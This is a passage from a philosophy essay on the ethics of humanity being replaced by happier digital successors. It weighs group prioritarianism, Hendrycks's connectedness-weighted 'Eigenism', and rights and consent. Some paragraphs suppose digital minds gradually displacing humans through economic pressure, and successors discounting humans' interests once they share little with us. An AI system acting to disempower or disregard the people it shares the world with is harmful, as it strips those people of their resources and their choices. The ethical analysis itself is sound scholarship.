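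The theory also has to avoid rewarding people for splitting groups. If a group with a welfare of 1,000 splits into two groups with 500 each, the square roots add up to 44.7 instead of 31.6, although nobody is better off. Hong therefore favours a principle on which we can't compare populations that contain different groups. This principle gives us no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but it also means we can't rank our two futures, since only one contains successors. Group prioritarianism is therefore more useful for sharing resources with successors who already exist than for deciding whether to create them.

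### Eigenism

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, departs further from impartiality. He thinks people should give weight to others' welfare according to how much of their own identity those others carry, including memories, values and shared history. The value of an outcome from the standpoint of a person or community *u* is

*S*ᵤ = Σᵢ *c*ᵤ(*i*) · *w*(*i*)

where *w*(*i*) is the welfare of individual *i* and *c*ᵤ(*i*) is that individual's connectedness to *u*. Egoists give themselves a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, while utilitarians give everyone 1. Hendrycks thinks the right figures lie in between.

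Public decisions are made from the standpoint of an existing community, with its laws, memories and relationships. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that would feel pleasure thousands of times more intense than ours. A utilitarian mayor might have to sell them. Hendrycks thinks the sale would betray the people whose common life the mayor is supposed to look after.

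In the version he prefers, people who carry the same piece of information share the credit for it, so making more copies of someone adds no connectedness. Suppose humans have a welfare of 80 and carry all of our community's pattern, while successors have a welfare of 90 and carry only a fifth of it. If humans remain, the value at any given time is 1 × 80 = 80. If successors replace them, it is 0.2 × 90 = 18, which is a serious loss whether there are 100 successors or 100 billion.

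Hendrycks also calculates that adding a vast population of barely happy strangers would make things worse for an existing community, because the strangers would take a share of the connectedness that belongs to happier people. That result depends on the newcomers being worse off. If 100 billion successors with a welfare of 90 joined the 10 billion humans in our example, the value would rise slightly, from 80 to about 82. Eigenism can therefore favour living beside successors while opposing replacement by them. Hendrycks wants new minds to join society gradually and form lasting relationships with particular people.

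If successors carried nine-tenths of our pattern, however, replacing humans with them would have a value of 0.9 × 90 = 81, slightly more than keeping humans. Human descendants might also lose most of our pattern. If each generation again keeps 99% of what the last one had, average connectedness to people alive now would be about 0.25 over 400 generations, giving the human future an average value of about 20. Digital successors who permanently preserved 30% of our pattern would have a value of 27. Eigenism therefore gives us strong reasons to look after our grandchildren, but it may not favour keeping humans for 100 centuries over replacing them with such successors.

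The main objection is that Eigenism gives too little weight to people with whom a community has little in common. Suppose a dam would give 10,000 townspeople one unit of welfare each, but take 50 units from each of 10,000 people in an isolated valley. If the valley people's connectedness to the town is a hundredth of the townspeople's, their loss counts as 5,000 against a gain of 10,000. Under Eigenism, the town should then build the dam, although it does fifty times as much harm as good.

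Hendrycks could reply that towns need laws and moral rules to cooperate, and that breaking them angers others and damages the town's reputation. But this protects the valley people only if someone finds out and objects, and we usually think that what happens to them matters anyway. A mayor may put the city's parks before a stranger's pleasure, but not before a stranger's life. Successors who followed Eigenism could treat humans as the town treats the valley people once they had little in common with us.

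### Rights and consent

Many of the worst ways to replace humanity would be wrong even if humanity had no special value. Suppose officials sterilised everyone, or took people's farms to make room for computers. Most people think individuals have rights over their bodies and property that others may not violate just to produce more welfare. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. It would be equally wrong to sterilise a population of happy digital minds to make room for happier ones, so this objection does not depend on Cohen's conservatism or on loyalty to humans.

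Some philosophers think a large enough benefit can override a right, so it might be permissible to break into a chemist's shop to stop an epidemic. But the usual examples involve preventing a disaster, and no one suffers if successors never exist. An act utilitarian, who judges each act only by its results, may still favour forced replacement in theory, though the terror it would cause and the risk of error count heavily against it in practice.

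Consent has to come from each person whose rights are at stake. If 99% of people voted to end humanity, they could choose not to have children, but they could not make that choice for the rest. In a world of 10 billion, the other 1% would be 100 million people, and with growth of 1% a year their descendants would number 10 billion in less than five centuries. As long as people are free to have children and can afford to raise them, humanity will end by choice only if practically everyone chooses not to have children.

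People could lose that freedom without anyone breaking a law. Hendrycks points out that economic forces could gradually remove human influence without open violence. If digital minds could pay far more than humans for land and energy, families might sell their homes and forgo children they could not support. Each sale would be voluntary in a narrow sense, but the sellers would have no acceptable alternative. Protecting people's choices may therefore require guaranteed resources as well as rules against theft and violence.

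The two-futures case involves none of this pressure. The last humans violate no one's rights by having no children, since possible people, human or artificial, have no right to be created. They would also be within their rights to have children and not create the successors. They can know all this and still not know which future they have more reason to choose.
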